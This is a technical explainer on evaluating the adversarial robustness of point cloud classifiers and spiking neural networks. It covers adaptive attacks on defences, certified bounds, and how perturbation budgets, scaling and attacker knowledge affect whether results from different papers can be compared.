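Point cloud networks are mostly differentiable, so attackers rarely need surrogates for the network itself. The difficulty comes from defences that delete, move or resample points before the network receives them. An attack that ignores such a defence optimises a cloud that the network never processes. Jung and colleagues' results for random sampling and outlier removal have this limitation.

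An adaptive attack includes the defence in its search. Against random sampling, the attacker can draw several random subsets at each step and average their gradients, which favours changes that work for most subsets. Wang and colleagues used the same technique against the random spikes of Poisson coding, with ten draws per step. Against an outlier filter, the attacker can keep added points about as close to their neighbours as the original points are. That distance is 0.11 in the earlier example of 1,024 points on a sphere, and the filter is unlikely to delete a point that close. A filter that the attacker knows about therefore acts like a tighter budget, and its value is the robust accuracy that remains under that budget.

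Sun and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, tailored attacks to published defences and reached a success rate of 100%. They also found that max pooling generally made adversarial training less effective. Pooling that sorts each feature's values and learns how to combine them gave much higher robust accuracy. One plausible reason is that max pooling passes gradients only through the critical points, so each training step corrects the network's response to only a small part of the cloud.

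### A certificate for replaced points

A certificate reverses the logic of an attack. It proves that no change within the budget alters the prediction, so the share of inputs that are both certified and correctly classified is a lower bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\le\text{robust accuracy}\le\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

If a method certifies 30% of inputs and the best attack leaves 50% correct, the model's true robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%. An input without a certificate may still be safe.

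PointGuard, a 2021 defence for point clouds, bases its certificates on voting. It classifies many small random subsets of the cloud and returns the most common label. An attacker who replaces a few points can affect only the subsets that contain those points.

The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose each subset has k of the N points and the attacker replaces r points. The chance that a random subset includes at least one replaced point is

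$$q=1-\binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

Let p₁ be the share of subsets that vote for the winning class and p₂ the share for the runner-up. In the worst case, every affected subset switches from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner loses at most q and the runner-up gains at most q. The prediction is safe if

$$p_1-p_2>2q .$$

For a cloud of 1,024 points, with subsets of 16 points and a 90% to 10% vote, the guarantee holds for up to 31 replaced points, or 3% of the cloud. With subsets of 64 and the same vote, it holds for only 7, or 10 if the vote is unanimous. Smaller subsets allow a larger certified budget but contain less of the shape for the classifier to use, which may lower the winning class's share of the vote.

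The budget here is a number of points, so the new points can be anywhere, including far outside the object. The certificate covers the voting system, not the network on its own. The program can sample only some of the possible subsets, so it estimates the vote shares, and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

### A certificate for spiking networks

Lun and colleagues mention interval bounds and randomised smoothing as ways to do certified training for spiking networks. The interval approach comes from a 2022 study by Liang and colleagues. According to Özdenizci and Legenstein, that study derived certified bounds on variants of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It uses two methods, S-IBP, which tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity in the network, and S-CROWN, which uses linear bounds that can be tighter.

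A single neuron can show how intervals work. In this example, the neuron has a leak factor of 0.5, a threshold of 1, and two input pixels, one with value 0.9 and weight 1.2 and the other with value 0.2 and weight −0.8. The input at each step is 0.92. With an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, each pixel can change by up to about 0.031, so the input lies between 0.857 and 0.983.

- At the first step, the potential equals the input and stays below 1, so the neuron is certain to be silent.
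- At the second step, half of the first potential remains and the input arrives again. The total lies between 1.29 and 1.47, so the neuron is certain to fire.

No attack within 8/255 can change either output. With a radius of 0.05, the first potential could be anywhere from 0.82 to 1.02. The neuron might or might not fire, so the calculation must pass both possible outputs, 0 and 1, to the next layer. This uncertainty tends to grow through the network and over time. The input is certified if, at the end, the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

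The certified budget in this example is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on pixel values. For a binary event grid, the same method can start from a limit on the number of flipped cells. If at most k cells flip, a neuron's total input changes by at most the sum of the k largest absolute weights on the cells that feed it.

### Why a proof for one budget may not cover another

A certificate covers only the changes in its budget. The certificate for 31 replaced points doesn't cover an attack that moves every point by 0.001, because that attack replaces all 1,024 points. A proof that shifting coordinates by up to 0.01 can't change the prediction doesn't cover moving one point by 0.02 along an axis or removing a point.

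A robustness guarantee for one budget applies to another only if the certified budget contains every change the other allows. An ℓ∞ certificate with radius ε also covers an ℓ2 budget of ε, because no single value can change by more than the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation. On a binary grid, a certificate for 2,000 flips covers retiming 1,000 spikes, because each move changes at most two cells. The reverse does not hold, because a certificate for retiming any number of spikes does not cover adding even one.

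## When can two robustness results be compared?

A robustness figure depends on the model, the budget and the attack. Two figures show which of two models is more robust only if the tests match in everything else that affects the result:

- the measure, including its exact formula, and the size of the budget
- the scaling of the inputs, and the number of points or time bins
- the test inputs, and which of them count in the denominator
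- the attacker's goal and knowledge of the model
- the strength of the attack

To match the strength of the attack across models, a researcher chooses settings that suit each model, because a surrogate gradient that works well on one spiking network may fail on another. When comparing two attacks, the researcher keeps the model fixed and changes the attack.

### The same radius in different tests

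*Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) both tested PointNet against 3D-Adv, a 2018 attack that shifts points. Both used 1,024-point clouds from ModelNet40 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.16 for moved points, but their results differed widely. The attack lowered PointNet's accuracy only from 87.64% to 85.58% in the 2023 paper, but succeeded 100% of the time in the 2025 paper.

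The main difference is what the attacker knew. Chen and colleagues gave the attack full access to the classifier. Ji and colleagues built the altered shapes against a separately trained PointNet with different settings, then tested them on the target classifier. The small changes that 3D-Adv makes often fail to fool another network.

The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much for spiking neural networks. Yu and colleagues attacked SpikingResformer directly on binary gesture recordings, with a total shift of up to 8,000 bins, and succeeded 98.4% of the time. When they instead built the altered recordings against VGGSNN with the same budget, the recordings fooled SpikingResformer 45.9% of the time.

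Differences in scaling can make two radii look closer than they are. *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2021) scaled each cloud to a cube with sides of length 2 and used a radius of 0.05, which is 2.5% of a side. Chen and colleagues scaled theirs to a "unit cube" and used a radius of 0.16. If that cube's sides have length 1, the radius is 16% of a side. Relative to the object's size, it is then 6.4 times the first radius, although the raw number is only 3.2 times as large.

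Sun and colleagues chose 0.05 because they judged that people can only just recognise shapes altered that much, though they don't describe testing this with people. If they are right, many changes within the larger radius would make objects unrecognisable.

### Rankings that change with the budget

The choice of budget can change which of two networks is more robust, even within one paper that uses the same recordings and the same attack. The table gives attack success rates from Yu and colleagues on binary grids. B∞ limits how far each spike can shift, B1 limits the total shift, and B0 limits the number of spikes moved.

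| Dataset and budget | Success against one network | Success against another |
|---|---|---|
| DVS-Gesture, B∞ = 1 | ResNet18, 98.9% | SpikingResformer, 92.1% |
| DVS-Gesture, B1 = 2,000 | ResNet18, 52.6% | SpikingResformer, 64.4% |
| DVS-Gesture, B0 = 2,000 | ResNet18, 67.9% | SpikingResformer, 90.9% |
| N-MNIST, B1 = 500 | ConvNet, 58.9% | VGGSNN, 26.4% |
| N-MNIST, B0 = 200 | ConvNet, 13.0% | VGGSNN, 18.3% |
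| N-MNIST, B0 = 300 | ConvNet, 53.1% | VGGSNN, 81.8% |

SpikingResformer is harder to fool than the other gesture network when the attacker may move every spike by one bin, but easier to fool when the number of moves is limited. On N-MNIST, VGGSNN is harder to fool under a limit on the total shift and easier under a limit on the number of moves.

With a few hundred recordings, some differences could be due to chance. The standard error of the difference between two success rates is roughly

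$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}},$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of attacked recordings. The gesture test set has 288 recordings, of which ResNet18 classified 274 correctly and SpikingResformer 264. At B1 = 2,000, the difference is 11.8 percentage points and the standard error 4.2, so the difference is 2.8 standard errors. At B0 = 2,000, it is almost 7. At B∞ = 1, only 3 of ResNet18's recordings survived, compared with 21 of SpikingResformer's. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the reversal.

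A smaller reversal is less certain. VGGSNN was easier to fool than SpikingResformer at B0 = 1,000 (55.8% against 43.8%) but slightly harder at B0 = 2,000 (87.2% against 90.9%). The difference is 2.8 standard errors at 1,000 but only 1.4 at 2,000, so the two networks may be about equally robust at that budget.

These calculations treat the two sets of recordings as independent, although they mostly overlap. A better check would compare the two networks' results on each recording they share. The calculations also account only for uncertainty from the choice of recordings. Training the same architecture again could give a different success rate, and estimating how different would require more than one trained network of each type.

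The reversal also appears in robust accuracy, which covers all 288 recordings. ResNet18 has the higher robust accuracy at B1 = 2,000 (45.1%, against 32.6% for SpikingResformer) but the lower at B∞ = 1 (1.0% against 7.3%).

### Competing ways to rank attacks

Researchers rank point cloud attacks either by their success rate within a fixed radius or by how much each attack distorts the shape when tuned for its highest success rate. The second approach also requires choosing a distortion score.

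The table compares the two approaches for five attacks. The success rates come from Ji and colleagues, who limited moved points to 0.16 and averaged the rates over classifiers and defences. The distortions come from *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field*, where every attack succeeded 100% of the time against PointNet on ModelNet40.

| Attack | Success within 0.16, transferred | Chamfer (× 10⁻⁴) | Hausdorff (× 10⁻²) | ℓ2 | Earth mover's (× 10⁻²) |
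|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.84% | 7.16 | 5.03 | 0.98 | 2.32 |
| SI-Adv | 36.15% | 2.77 | 2.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GeoA³ | 18.83% | 4.65 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 2.32 |
| IFGM | 13.98% | 4.04 | 5.57 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 3D-Adv | 12.49% | 6.12 | 4.37 | 0.86 | 1.41 |

PGD has the highest success rate but also the largest Chamfer distance. GeoA³, the geometry-aware attack of Wen and colleagues, has by far the lowest Hausdorff distance but the highest ℓ2 norm. It makes many moderate changes and avoids large ones, which keeps its Hausdorff distance low because that metric records only the largest change. IFGM, an iterative gradient attack, has a lower Chamfer distance than GeoA³ but a Hausdorff distance eleven times as high.

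Neither approach gives a general ranking of attacks. The fixed-radius column measures how well perturbations built against one network transfer to others, and larger perturbations often transfer better. Ji and colleagues describe a trade-off between transferring well and being hard to notice. The success rates also seem to include ordinary mistakes, since 3D-Adv's 12.49% is barely higher than the roughly 12% of unaltered shapes that the same models misclassify.

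Comparing attacks by their reported distortion favours those that try to reduce that distortion measure. A PGD attack that uses much of its allowed budget might also succeed with a much smaller perturbation, so its high distortion doesn't show that PGD needs large changes.

The order of two attacks by Chamfer distance can also change between papers. For PointNet on ModelNet40, Chen and colleagues report a lower distance for 3D-Adv (4.60) than for GeoA³ (6.55), in the same units as the table. In the point-to-surface paper, GeoA³ has the lower distance. All four results are at 100% success, so the reversal is probably due to differences in the attacks' settings, the scaling of the clouds or the trained networks.

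Which attack ranks best depends on the score used. *Topo-ADV* compares eleven attacks on curvature standard deviation distance (CSD), which measures how much the variation in curvature changes. HiT-Adv, an attack that deforms the shape, has the best CSD against PointNet on ModelNet40, at 0.47. In Chen and colleagues' table for the same classifier and dataset, HiT-Adv has the worst Chamfer distance of ten attacks, about 55 times that of their own best attack.

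*Topo-ADV* has the best uniformity score by far, 0.012 compared with 0.288 for HiT-Adv, but its CSD of 2.85 against DGCNN is the second worst of the eleven. *Topo-ADV* argues that people are sensitive to uneven spacing, which would favour the uniformity score, but doesn't test this with observers.

The same paper's separate comparison with an attack called CFG shows that a row of scores needs checking too. The paper lists a Hausdorff distance of 0.36 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.22 for CFG. On the same scale, the Hausdorff distance can't exceed the ℓ2 distance, because a point can't be further from its nearest original point than it moved, and no point can move further than the ℓ2 norm of the whole cloud's changes. At least one of the two figures must therefore be on another scale. The same may be true of CFG's Chamfer distance of 0.32, which the paper compares with 0.0024 for its own attack.

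The best attack for testing a model's robustness is the one that leaves the lowest accuracy within the stated budget. Distortion scores matter when a researcher claims that an attack is hard to notice. In that case, the researcher should choose which score to use before seeing the results and explain the choice.

### When every attack succeeds

A budget is saturated when the attack succeeds on nearly every input, so a larger budget can barely raise the success rate. *Topo-ADV* tested its attack on PointNet with limits of 0.55, 0.75 and 1.0 on the distance each point may move, and the success rates were 99.86%, 99.90% and 99.95%. ModelNet40 has 2,468 test shapes, so the difference between the first and last rates is at most about two shapes.

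The other scores hardly changed either. The uniformity score was 0.0121 at all three limits, which suggests that the attack seldom made changes larger than the smallest limit allowed. In the comparison with CFG, the attack's average ℓ2 distance was 0.54. If that is the norm of the whole cloud's changes, a typical attack would stay within the limit of 0.55 even if all of the change were to a single point. The paper would have to test much smaller limits to find where the attack begins to fail, although it describes these as relatively small.

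When a perturbation budget is so large that an attack almost always succeeds, the results don't show which model is more robust. Suppose an attack needs a radius of 0.02 to fool one classifier on nearly every shape and 0.30 to fool another. At 0.55, it succeeds almost 100% of the time against both. Yu and colleagues' results on binary CIFAR10-DVS grids show the same effect. At B∞ = 1, the success rate is 100% for all three networks, but at B1 = 2,000, it is 51% for ResNet18, 47% for VGGSNN and 84% for SpikingResformer.

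If an attack succeeds on all 100 recordings in a sample, its true success rate could still be as low as about 97%, at 95% confidence. Models also can't be told apart at very small budgets, where the attack almost always fails.

When an attack succeeds on almost every shape within a fixed budget, the size of the successful perturbations can still show a difference in robustness between models. Chen and colleagues' subset attack succeeded on 100% of ModelNet40 shapes for both PointNet and DGCNN, with an average ℓ2 norm of 0.16 for PointNet and 0.30 for DGCNN. The order reversed on ScanObjectNN, which contains real scans, with 0.22 for PointNet (at 99.5% success) and 0.14 for DGCNN. A ranking from one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

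### Added, moved and removed points

In the 2023 benchmark, the attacker can add 100 points, remove 200 or move points within a radius of 0.16. The table gives the accuracy of five of the benchmark's eight classifiers, all without a defence. The last column gives accuracy under PGD, the strongest attack on average.

| Classifier | No attack | 100 points added | 200 points removed | Points moved by PGD |
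|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.6% | 71.8% | 59.6% | 34.3% |
| PointNet++ | 89.3% | 72.4% | 71.5% | 15.6% |
| DGCNN | 89.4% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 19.0% |
| PointConv | 88.7% | 85.2% | 76.5% | 9.8% |
| PCT | 90.0% | 82.3% | 71.3% | 32.3% |

PointConv has the highest accuracy of the eight classifiers when the attacker adds or removes points but the lowest when PGD moves them, so calling it either the most or the least robust would be misleading.

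Ji and colleagues conclude that attacks that add points have difficulty affecting existing models, because these attacks had a low success rate. Their evidence covers only attacks built against another network. As with moved points, an attacker with full access to the target model could do much better with the same 100 points.

The 2021 study also found that the ranking depends on the operation. Sun and colleagues let the attacker either remove 100 points or add 100 points that start at existing positions and move by up to 0.05. They attacked normally trained classifiers, then trained new ones against each attack. The table gives accuracies on ScanObjectNN.

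| Classifier | Ordinary: no attack, removed, added | Trained against removal: no attack, removed | Trained against adding: no attack, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 69.8%, 48.5%, 57.6% | 70.9%, 64.2% | 69.0%, 59.4% |
| DGCNN | 79.3%, 60.9%, 38.0% | 76.2%, 77.1% | 77.4%, 63.5% |
| PCT | 74.2%, 56.1%, 39.6% | 73.3%, 73.7% | 72.1%, 56.8% |

With ordinary training, DGCNN is the most accurate of the three when the attacker removes points and the least accurate when the attacker adds them. After adversarial training against each attack, DGCNN is the most accurate in both cases. Sun and colleagues describe DGCNN as the most robust architecture and attribute this to the way it combines features from neighbouring points. Their results support the claim for adversarially trained models, but not for ordinarily trained models when the attacker adds points.

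Two of the accuracies under removal are higher than the accuracy without an attack. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy if the budget allows the attacker to leave the input unchanged. The removal attack always deletes 100 points, even from a shape that the classifier already gets wrong, and a network trained on clouds with points removed may classify them slightly better than complete ones. To measure a budget of up to 100 removed points, a tester should count a shape as robust only if the classifier is right on the original and on every altered version the attack tries.

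### Averages and the worst case

The benchmark ranks defences by average accuracy, and its best defence averages 83.45%. That average gives accuracy on unaltered shapes the same weight as accuracy under each of the eleven attacks. Over the attacks alone, the best defence averages 83.07%. For DGCNN, the table compares average accuracy with the lowest accuracy under any single attack.

| Defence | Average over eleven attacks | Lowest accuracy |
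|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 19.0% |
| Outlier filter | 72.7% | 18.0% |
| Rebuilding the surface (IF-Defense) | 78.4% | 40.3% |
| Training on added, removed and moved points | 81.1% | 61.1% |
| All three defences combined | 83.7% | 72.9% |

The outlier filter raises the average by almost 5 percentage points but doesn't improve the worst case. An attacker who can choose among the eleven attacks would pick PGD, and the filter doesn't help against it.

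Averages also depend on which attacks the tester includes. Dropping the three attacks that are weakest on average lowers undefended DGCNN's average from 67.9% to 60.9%, and adding more weak attacks would raise it.

When several attacks share one budget, the tester should take the worst result for each input rather than average across attacks, as Özdenizci and Legenstein did with their gradient estimates. This applies to nine of the benchmark's eleven attacks, which all move points within a radius of 0.16. Averaging is reasonable across different budgets, because a defender may face many kinds of attack and one extreme test shouldn't decide the overall result.

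The share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every attack can be no higher than its lowest accuracy under any single attack, and it may be lower. If accuracy is 70% under one attack and 80% under another, the model classifies between 50% and 70% of inputs correctly under both, depending on how many inputs are misclassified under both attacks.

Adding 100 points, removing 200 and moving points by 0.16 have no common scale, so the minimum robust accuracy across them mostly shows which budget is the most generous. Reporting the three results separately is more informative. For undefended DGCNN, robust accuracy is at most 83.7% when points are added, 73.1% when they are removed and 19.0% when they are moved. Anyone who wants a single number has to decide how likely each kind of attack is, and should state that assumption.

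### Does robustness to one budget carry over to another?

The training results for added and removed points in the 2021 tables are not enough to answer this question, because each trained network was tested only against the attack used in its training. The benchmark's results are more useful here. Its mixed training used 200 added points, 300 removed points and PGD at a radius of 0.20, all larger than the budgets used in testing.

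For DGCNN, this training raised accuracy under PGD from 19.0% to 81.4%. Accuracy rose much less under two other attacks that move points, from 51.0% to 66.3% for SI-Adv and from 57.3% to 61.1% for L3A. A radius of 0.20 includes every change that 0.16 allows, so a network robust to every change within 0.20 would have resisted all three attacks. The training protected DGCNN against changes that resemble PGD's more than against other changes within the budget.

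(Some of the benchmark's figures for mixed training look unreliable. For four other classifiers, they are identical to those for IF-Defense under two attacks, and the paper gives two different results for PointNet under SI-Adv, 76.26% and 53.08%.)

Yu and colleagues test carry-over more fully. They trained VGGSNN on integer gesture grids against retiming under three budgets, and also against changed values and flipped cells. The table gives robust accuracy under retiming. For ordinary training and for training against changed values or flips, this is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. They tried two settings each for training against changed values and against flips, and the table uses the one with the higher clean accuracy.

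| Trained against | No attack | B∞ = 1 | B1 = 8,000 | B0 = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 94.8% | 32.3% | 42.7% | 30.9% |
| Changed values (ℓ∞) | 71.9% | 36.8% | 42.7% | 45.1% |
| Flipped cells | 77.8% | 35.1% | 44.1% | 47.2% |
| Retiming, B∞ = 1 | 52.1% | 27.1% | 34.7% | 39.2% |
| Retiming, B1 = 8,000 | 68.8% | 40.6% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| Retiming, B0 = 4,000 | 72.2% | 41.0% | 51.4% | 51.4% |

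Training on flipped cells also gave the network some robustness to retiming. Its training data included no retimed recordings, but its accuracy at B0 = 4,000 was 16 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. At the other two budgets, its accuracy was barely higher.

Training against a budget doesn't guarantee the best result at that budget. The network trained against B∞ = 1 did worse at B∞ = 1 than every other network in the table, including the ordinary one, probably because training had badly reduced its clean accuracy. The network trained against B1 = 8,000 did better at B0 = 4,000 than the network trained against B0 = 4,000.

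Unless one budget contains the other, carry-over therefore has to be measured.

### What a comparable report contains

A reader can compare a result with others if the report states the units, the scaling, the denominator and the attack settings, and gives accuracy at several budgets, from zero to a budget large enough to defeat the model. Plotting accuracy against budget shows where the models' accuracies differ and whether their ranking changes. It also helps check the attack, because if an attacker who may move points anywhere still can't defeat a classifier, the search is faulty. Retiming attacks are an exception. They can't remove spikes, so accuracy may stay above zero even when every spike may move freely.

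An input on which the attack fails counts as correct in the accuracy curve, and it ranks above every successful attack when the median perturbation size is calculated. An input that the attack breaks at a small budget also counts as broken at every larger one, so the curve never rises as the budget grows.

Here is how the details might look for two invented tests:

| Detail | Invented point cloud test | Invented spike test |
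|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 chairs, 1,024 points each | 400 gesture recordings of 1.5 seconds |
| Scaling or format | Centred and scaled to a sphere of radius 1; typical real radius 0.6 m | Binary grid, 10 bins of 150 ms, 327,680 cells, median of 60,000 spikes |
| Allowed changes | Move points; no adding or removing | Move spikes by at most one bin (150 ms); no adding or removing |
| Size of the budget | Largest straight-line distance any point moves | Number of spikes moved |
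| Attacker | Full access, any wrong answer counts | Full access, any wrong answer counts |
| Attack | Auto-PGD, 200 steps, 5 random starts, 2 loss functions | Retiming search, 100 steps, 5 random starts, 3 surrogate gradients |
| Correct without an attack | 900 of 1,000 | 380 of 400 |

The results for the chairs could be:

| Radius | On a typical chair | Still correct | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
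|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cm | 900 | 90.0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.6 cm | 810 | 81.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 1.2 cm | 640 | 64.0% | 28.9% |
| 0.05 | 3 cm | 310 | 31.0% | 65.6% |
| 0.10 | 6 cm | 80 | 8.0% | 91.1% |
| 0.20 | 12 cm | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Half of the 900 chairs that count towards the attack success rate fail by some radius between 0.02 and 0.05, so the median perturbation size lies in that range. With 1,000 chairs, the robust accuracy of 31% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so another classifier with 33% at the same radius would not be clearly better.

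The results for the gestures could be:

| Spikes moved, at most | Share of a typical recording's spikes | Cells changed, at most | Still correct | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 380 | 95.0% | 0% |
| 250 | 0.4% | 500 | 342 | 85.5% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.8% | 1,000 | 285 | 71.3% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 2,000 | 152 | 38.0% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 3.3% | 4,000 | 38 | 9.5% | 90% |
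| 4,000 | 6.7% | 8,000 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The changed-cells column lists the matching budgets for flip attacks. If another tester divides the same recordings into 20 bins, a two-bin limit allows the same 150-millisecond shift, but the move counts still wouldn't be equivalent.
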